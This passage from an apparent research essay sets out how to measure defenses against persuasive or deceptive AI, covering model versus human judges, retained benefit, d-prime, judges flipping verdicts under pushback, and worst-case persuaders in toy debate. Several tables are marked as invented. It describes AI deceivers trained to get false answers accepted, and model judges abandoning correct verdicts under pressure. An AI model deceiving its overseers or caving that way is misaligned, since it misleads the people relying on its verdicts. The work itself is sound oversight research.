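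|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% |

Against the scripted target, o3 did no better than chance and much worse than human persuaders. Against people, it did as well as human persuaders or better, though the differences were not statistically significant. An experimenter who had tested o3 only on the scripted target would have rejected it as a weak persuader.

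The researchers then applied the program's rule to the conversations with people who had assigned preferences. The facts o3 revealed would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People were easier to persuade partly because they volunteered what they knew and wanted. Also, when two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, while people may have chosen the one the persuader wanted. Gullibility alone does not explain the difference, because people never chose a worse proposal than the program would have, and in 19% of conversations they chose a better one.

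That limits what the experiment can show about defenses, since persuading someone to make a good choice is not a false acceptance. The scripted program also differs from a model judge, which might be as accommodating as people are. The samples are small too, with only 43 o3 conversations in the second row of the table and 23 in the third, because the researchers excluded about 60% of the conversations with people, mostly because the target's first choice did not fit their preferences. Still, the contrast between 6% and 51% is large enough to show that a persuader can fail on an artificial target because of how the target was built.

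### Searching on models and confirming on people

Searching with model judges can find weaknesses that people share. For example, the biased debate speeches by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues passed a test on six model judges and then also shifted people's verdicts. The search is therefore worth running, provided that the final measure of how well an attack works comes from tests on people.

The experimenter should give the model judges the same defense as the people, and use several different models so that one model's quirks have less effect. People should also judge a sample of the arguments periodically during the search. If an argument succeeds with models but fails with people, the experimenter can retrain or replace the judges that accepted it, much as Kirchner and colleagues did with sneaky solutions.

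Held-out human judges then need to see more than the winners of the search. If they see only arguments that fooled the models, the experiment can find quirks but not weaknesses that only people have. The final test should therefore include persuaders that the models rated poorly, and some that came from elsewhere, such as skilled people. These invented rates of false acceptance, all for judges with the defense, show why:

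| Deceiver | Model judges | People |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10% | 15% |
| The same model with best-of-N | 25% | 20% |
| The same model after training | 60% | 30% |
| A program that repeats its claim | 45% | 5% |
| Skilled people | 15% | 35% |

Across the first three deceivers, the correlation between the two columns is almost 1, and the model judges look like excellent substitutes for people. Across all five, it is about zero, because the fourth deceiver exploits a quirk of the models and the fifth exploits a weakness that only people have. The experimenter should therefore list the deceivers alongside the correlation, since leaving out ones like the last two can make it much higher.

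Even a perfect correlation between the error rates of model judges and people does not make the rates interchangeable. After training, the model in the example fools 60% of model judges but only 30% of people. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found a related problem in a general evaluation of 54 model judges. Although 36 correlated strongly with people, only 27 passed a further test of whether they agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. Readers therefore need error rates for both model judges and people, on true answers as well as false ones.

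The correlation must also be measured across enough persuaders. With five persuaders, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.99, which is so wide that the result is almost uninformative. With 20, the interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.92. Each persuader also needs many human verdicts, because random error in its score will usually make the correlation look weaker than it is. If 20 persuaders each write five true and five false arguments, and 20 people judge each argument, the test needs 4,000 judgments. At 15 pence each, the rate Kleinberg and colleagues paid, these would cost £600.

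A high correlation between model and human judgments applies only to the defense and the kinds of persuader tested. If the experimenter changes the defense or trains the persuader much further, people need to judge a new sample.

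## How to measure and report what a defense loses

The experiments described so far produce error rates for judges under several conditions. Researchers still have to use these rates to estimate how much effectiveness the defense lost when persuaders adapted, and to work out how uncertain that estimate is.

### Retained benefit

Let *A*(*d*, *b*) be the accuracy of judges who use a defense *d* against persuaders with an adaptation budget *b*. Let *A*(none, *b*) be the accuracy of judges without the defense, against persuaders who had the same budget. The benefit of the defense at that budget is

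*B*(*b*) = *A*(*d*, *b*) − *A*(none, *b*)

and the retained benefit is *B*(*b*) / *B*(0), where *B*(0) is the benefit in the static test. An invented example shows how this works:

| | Before adaptation | After adaptation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the defense | 55% | 52% | −3 |
| Accuracy with the defense | 70% | 58% | −12 |
| Benefit in points | 15 | 6 | −9 |

Accuracy fell by 12 points among judges with the defense and by 3 points among judges without it, so 9 of the 12 points are due to persuaders adapting to the defense. This reduced the defense's benefit from 15 points to 6, so it retains 40% of its benefit.

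The persuaders who produced the 52% must have used their budget on judges without the defense. In the earlier invented example of trained deceivers, the rule reduced false acceptance by only 6 points when both groups of judges faced the deceiver trained against the rule. But an organization deciding whether to adopt the rule should compare the 44% false acceptance in that test with the 56% among unaided judges facing a deceiver trained on them, because deceivers will adapt to whatever its judges do. By that comparison, 12 points of the rule's original 20-point reduction remain, or 60% instead of 30%. Testing both groups of judges against the same deceivers is still useful when deceivers can't tell who uses the rule.

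The ratio can mislead if it is reported alone. It is undefined when the static benefit is zero, and it can exceed 100% for a defense that hardly works. When Kleinberg and colleagues had a model make lies appear truthful, the detail rule's advantage over direct judgment rose from 0.37 to 0.46. By this ratio the rule retained 124% of its benefit, even though readers who used it could no longer reliably tell true stories from false ones.

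The ratio is also very noisy. Suppose each of the four accuracies in the table comes from 400 independent verdicts. The 95% confidence interval is then about 8 to 22 points for the static benefit and about −1 to 13 points for the benefit after adaptation. The interval for the retained benefit runs from slightly below 0% to slightly above 100%, so we learn almost nothing about it from 1,600 verdicts. With 4,000 verdicts per condition, that interval narrows to 25% to 57%. Researchers should therefore report both benefits in points, with their intervals, next to the ratio.

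### Error rates and *d*′

Accuracy can also hide which kind of mistake a persuader causes. Pfründer and colleagues report almost the same classifier accuracy on stories rewritten by people (48%) and by Llama (46%), although Llama's rewrites got far more lies accepted.

Signal detection theory offers a way to summarize the two error rates without mixing up a judge's skill with the judge's general level of trust. It assumes that every answer leaves the judge with some impression of how credible it is. True answers seem more credible on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the judge accepts everything above some cutoff. The measure *d*′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average impressions of true and false answers, in standard deviations. If both kinds follow a bell curve with the same spread,

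*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms).

Hits are the share of true answers that the judge accepts, and false alarms are the share of false answers that the judge accepts. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve. For example, *z*(80%) is 0.84, because 80% of a bell curve lies below a point 0.84 standard deviations above its average.

| Judges | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Accuracy | *d*′ |
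|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before persuaders adapt | 80% | 30% | 75% | 1.37 |
| After persuaders adapt | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 |
| Before persuaders adapt, with a stricter cutoff | 39% | 5% | 67% | 1.37 |
| Rejecting everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

In the second row, false acceptance doubles. False rejection stays at 20%, so the judges' cutoff hasn't moved. The false answers have become more convincing, and *d*′ falls by more than half.

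The judge in the third row accepts fewer false answers only by becoming more distrustful. False acceptance falls from 30% to 5%, but the judge now rejects 61% of true answers and is no better at telling true answers from false ones. A report that gave only the false acceptance rate would make this look like a great success.

A second measure, *c*, describes the judge's general tendency to accept or reject. It is minus half the sum of *z*(hits) and *z*(false alarms), so a positive value means the judge leans toward rejecting. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to people who received advice from an AI, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions. When the advice contradicted their own view, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These rates correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63,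 which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and tended strongly to ignore it.

Whether more suspicion helps depends on how many of the answers are false. If 10% are false, the first judge in the table is right 79% of the time and the stricter one 45%. If 90% are false, the first judge is right 71% of the time and the stricter one 89%. Experimenters usually make half of the answers false, so readers need both error rates to work out how accurate judges would be where they plan to use the defense.

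### Defenses that only make people suspicious

This problem has already affected research on inoculation. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reviews research finding that people tend to believe what they hear and recognize truths better than lies. If a test uses only false claims, any added suspicion counts as a success.

Bad News, an online game designed to inoculate players against misinformation, seemed to work by this standard. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed all the available data using signal detection theory. They found that in all but two cases, the game made people more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true from false. In one experiment with 198 people, players became clearly more suspicious (*d* = 0.47), but their ability to tell true from false barely changed (*d* = 0.09, not significant).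 *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a separate experiment with much the same result.

The original report of the 198-person experiment left out the ratings of its three true items, and nobody could have noticed the problem without them. Model judges can shift in the same way. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), models given material on the verifiability approach became more inclined to call statements lies in four of five collections.

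### When *d*′ needs care

A judge who accepts no false answers has a false-alarm rate of zero, for which *z* is minus infinity. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of answers accepted and 1 to the total, separately for true and false answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones. With it, a judge who rejects every answer gets a *d*′ of 0, as they should, if they saw 20 true and 20 false answers, but 0.27 if they saw 20 true and 40 false, only because the numbers are unequal. Experimenters can avoid this by giving every judge as many true answers as false ones.

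A high *d*′ also doesn't guarantee safety. The classifier's *d*′ was about −0.12 against people and 0.41 against Llama, but it still let most of Llama's lies through because it accepted nearly everything Llama rewrote. Researchers should report both error rates first and use *d*′ to help interpret them.

Debates need a different formula because the judge chooses between two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. Here *d*′ is √2 times *z*(accuracy). In Michael and colleagues' human debates, 84% accuracy gives a *d*′ of about 1.41. In their human consultancies, judges accepted roughly 88% of true answers and 40% of false ones, which gives about 1.43. By this rough calculation, judges were about equally sensitive in both formats, and debate's 10-point advantage in accuracy could come from letting them compare two cases. That advantage would still be real, but it would not show that opponents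 make lies easier to detect.

### Benefit against budget

One retained benefit describes a defense at one budget. Researchers can show more by testing after several amounts of adaptation, each time with new questions and held-out judges, and plotting the benefit against the budget. These invented figures extend the first example:

| Practice attempts | Accuracy without the defense | Accuracy with the defense | Benefit in points | Retained benefit |
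|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 70% | 15 | 100% |
| 1 | 54% | 66% | 12 | 80% |
| 3 | 53% | 61% | 8 | 53% |
| 10 | 52% | 58% | 6 | 40% |
| 30 | 52% | 58% | 6 | 40% |

A study that allowed one attempt would report that the defense keeps 80% of its benefit. The longer study finds that it keeps only 40%, with no further decline after ten attempts. This plateau does not show that the defense will always be worth at least 6 points.

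A flat curve shows only that these persuaders stopped improving. They may have run out of ideas, grown tired, or had too few verdicts to tell a better argument from a worse one. For example, the debating champions' curve was nearly flat because coaching improved them by only one point, but the AI that had beaten them was still four points ahead.

Researchers can test this explanation by bringing in new persuaders when the curve flattens and giving them a record of everything the first group tried. If the benefit falls again, the curve had flattened because of the first group's limits. If it doesn't, the defense has passed a harder test, though better persuaders may still reduce the benefit.

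### Reporting by level of pressure

Persuaders also differ in how they attack, and a report can give a separate result for each kind of attack. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta took this approach with nine language models acting as judges. Each model gave a verdict on questions such as whether a chatbot's reply was unsafe or whether a person had written a text. It then faced ten turns of pushback, even if its verdict was right.

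At the first four levels, the model faced the same scripted challenge every turn. The fifth level mixed the scripts. At the sixth, another model read the conversation so far and wrote each new challenge. The table shows the published rates averaged across 14 judging tasks.

| Kind of pressure | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 22% |
| A counterargument | 19% |
| A claim of expert authority | 22% |
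| A made-up consensus of other reviewers | 44% |
| A mixture of these | 34% |
| Adaptive persuaders | 73% |

The last figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because a verdict counts as changed if any of three persuaders changed it. A single adaptive conversation changed roughly half of the verdicts, but the rate varied widely by persuader. Against judges from other companies, GPT-5.4 changed 62% of verdicts, Claude 4.6 Opus 47% and Grok-4.1 Reasoning 36%. A study that used only Grok would have made the judges look much more stable.

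The turn-by-turn results include a misleading flat curve. Judges kept about 80% of their verdicts under each of the three mildest scripts, and this share hardly changed after the second turn. An experimenter who used only those scripts might have concluded that the remaining 80% were secure. Against the adaptive persuaders, judges also kept about 80% after one turn, but they continued to lose verdicts until the tenth.

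Two other features of the study are worth copying. The researchers measured how often verdicts changed when they only repeated the question, added random characters or swapped the order of two arguments. This happened 2% to 9% of the time, depending on the model, so changes at that rate can occur without persuasion. They also recorded whether each change was for the better. Under scripted pressure, 56% to 63% of changes moved away from the correct label, and under adaptive pressure 70% did. If 60 of 100 changes are harmful and the other 40 are improvements, the judges end up with only 20 fewer correct verdicts.

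The study deliberately chose hard cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the data sets, the share of verdicts changed by the scripts was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the adaptive persuaders did as well as they had on the hard cases. The study had no human judges, and its model judges had no special defense, so the percentages are weak evidence of how people would do. The reporting method would work equally well for human judges.

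### The strongest possible persuader

Even an adaptive persuader may be far from the worst one possible. Nobody can calculate the most misleading argument for a person, but it can be done in a toy version of debate with images. A small neural network acts as the judge and has to recognize an image, such as a handwritten digit, from 4 of its 36 squares. The persuader sees the whole image, names an answer and chooses which squares to reveal. A computer can try all 58,905 ways to choose four squares and find the one that makes the judge most confident in that answer.

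This persuader names whichever answer it can make most convincing, rather than being assigned a false one. It therefore answers wrongly when it can make a false answer look better than the true one. The researchers could also weaken it by making it pick at random from its best few choices, its best few thousand, or all of them.

On a set of digits altered to remove the simplest clues, the weakest persuader, which revealed squares at random, named the right digit 95% of the time, while the strongest did so 72% of the time. When an equally strong opponent chose two of the four squares, accuracy was 93%. Across six sets of images, the strongest persuader working alone was 3 to 23 percentage points less accurate than the weakest.

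On these digits, the judge's own accuracy first rose as the persuader became stronger, because a better persuader revealed more informative squares. It peaked at 79% and then dropped to 72% as the persuader began to exploit the judge's mistakes. On five of the six sets, the peak came between 78% and 95% of the way to full strength. A researcher whose strongest persuader was slightly too weak to reach the peak would have concluded that stronger persuaders help the judge.

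Sampling can easily miss this drop. A random sample of 100 of the 58,905 choices has a 63% chance of including at least one of the top 1%, but only a 0.2% chance of including the very best. When the most damaging choices are rare, a persuader that picks the best of a sample will look much safer than one that can search every choice.

The judge in these tests had learned only from randomly chosen squares. When the researchers trained judges on squares that the persuaders picked, debate no longer had a meaningful advantage over consultancy. Much of debate's apparent benefit may therefore have come from protecting a judge who didn't know how persuaders choose. But those runs searched only about 1,300 choices per image, so they don't show how the trained judges would do against the strongest persuader.

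A person could make far too many arguments for an experiment to search them all, so a study with human judges can only report the most effective persuader it found. It is wrong to call that result the "worst case", because a more effective persuader may exist.

### How much evidence the verdicts contain

Verdicts on arguments by the same persuader tend to resemble each other, so many verdicts on one persuader can provide little evidence about persuaders in general. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of variation in verdicts that comes from differences between persuaders. If each persuader receives *m* verdicts and the correlation is *r*, then *n* verdicts provide about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones.

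With 20 persuaders, 30 verdicts each and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.9, so the 600 verdicts give about as much precision as 154 independent ones. For an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 8 points instead of 4. The table shows the precision of other designs with the same correlation.

| Persuaders | Verdicts each | Total verdicts | Equivalent independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
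| 20 | 30 | 600 | 154 |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 194 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 316 |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 500 |

Collecting ten times as many verdicts on the same 20 persuaders adds very little information, and no number of them would provide more information than 200 independent verdicts. Recruiting more persuaders helps much more, though skilled ones may be hard to find.

Judges and questions cause the same difficulty, because some judges trust everyone and some questions mislead everyone. A model with random effects can account for all of this by estimating the defense's average effect while allowing each persuader, judge and question to differ from the average. It should also let the defense's effect vary, since a rule may work on some questions and fail on others. In their experiments with debating champions, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used random effects for persuaders and for the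 people they tried to persuade. In the classifier study, the choice of story accounted for 22% of the variation in how far attackers moved the classifier's confidence.

Too few questions can undermine an otherwise large study. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about four detective stories. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (*p* < 0.001). But each story was debated in only one speaking order, so the result compares two stories with two others. One unusually hard story could explain much of the gap, however many people judged it.

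Their main result, that biased rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, is less vulnerable to differences in difficulty between stories. Each story had versions favoring each side, so a hard story could not produce the shift by itself. But the rewriting may have worked much better on some stories than on others. The main analysis has no term for the story, and four stories would be too few to measure this variation well.

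### Lucky winners and empty results

The highest score in a large group is usually partly luck. Suppose 50 false arguments would each fool 20% of judges, and 20 judges read each one. The best-scoring argument will appear to fool about 42% on average. If the researchers then show it to 200 new judges, only about 40 of them (20%) will accept it. The worst result reported for a defense should always come from such a second test. When the test is of a persuader rather than a single argument, the second test needs new questions as well as new judges.

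Random-effects models pull each persuader's estimate toward the group average, more strongly when there are fewer data. This makes a lucky persuader less likely to look exceptional, but it can also hide one who really is. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated their 318 human results with and without this adjustment. Without it, 3 were nominally better than the AI at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 16, so those three are no evidence that anyone was better.

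A defense that nobody has beaten may have faced too few attempts. Zero successes in 60 independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 5%, because at that rate all 60 would fail about 5% of the time. At a 5% success rate, someone who can make 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that upper limit down to 1%, researchers need about 300 independent attempts, all of them failures.

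Showing one argument to 60 judges doesn't count as 60 attempts to find an argument that works. If six persuaders make ten attempts each, and attempts by the same persuader have a correlation of 0.1, the 60 attempts are equivalent to about 32 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises to about 9%. Either way, the limit applies only to persuaders like those tested, with the same access and budget.

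Researchers can also create false results by choosing when to stop collecting verdicts. If they check for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as one appears, they have about a 14% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, instead of the 5% the usual test is supposed to allow. They should therefore publish the number of verdicts and the rule for stopping before the final test begins.

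### What to report

How researchers treat failed or invalid attempts can change the result a lot. Pfründer and colleagues collected 330 attack sequences from people and 330 from Llama. They excluded 107 of the human sequences because participants had failed attention checks or the rewritten stories fitted the original summaries poorly, and 52 of Llama's because at least one version was too short. Among the rest, people succeeded 52% of the time and Llama 54%. If all the excluded sequences count as failures, the rates fall to about 35% and 45%. A persuader who changes the claim has failed, but one who ignored the instructions tells us little about the defense. Readers therefore need the number of exclusions of each kind to decide which to count as failures.

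A report should include how long judges take, because a defense may work only by making people spend longer. Berger and colleagues found that accuracy was 4.5 points higher when a person and an AI judged separately, with a second person settling disagreements, than when the AI gave advice. But 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person. A decision rule that doubles reading time should be compared with unaided judges who get twice as long, or with two unaided judges per answer.

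Hackenburg and colleagues' table of each group's pay, bonuses, notice, practice and coaching is a good model for describing the persuaders. The checklist below adds the other facts readers need, filled in with invented entries for a study of a decision rule.

| Item | What to state | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What persuaders knew about the defense and the judges | A full description of the rule, and verdicts without reasons |
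| Budget | Attempts, hours, verdicts or training steps before the final test | Ten practice arguments over five hours, with 20 verdicts on each |
| Pay | Hourly pay and bonuses, for honest persuaders as well as deceivers | £15 an hour, plus £1 for each judge who accepted the assigned answer |
| Persuader skill | How researchers found the persuaders, and evidence that they can deceive unaided judges | The best 40 of 300 entrants, who fooled 48% of unaided judges in a second test |
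| Stopping rule | When practice and data collection ended, and who decided this in advance | All ten practice arguments for everyone, and a published target of 4,000 final verdicts |
| Failed attempts | Every attempt made, with the number and reason for each exclusion | 400 practice arguments, of which 23 changed the claim and counted as failures |
| Average and worst persuader | Both error rates for the average persuader, and for the worst after a second test | False acceptance of 41% on average and 57% for the worst, with false rejection of 43% and 45% |
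| Judge time | Minutes per verdict with and without the defense, including training | Four minutes with the rule and two without, plus ten minutes of training |
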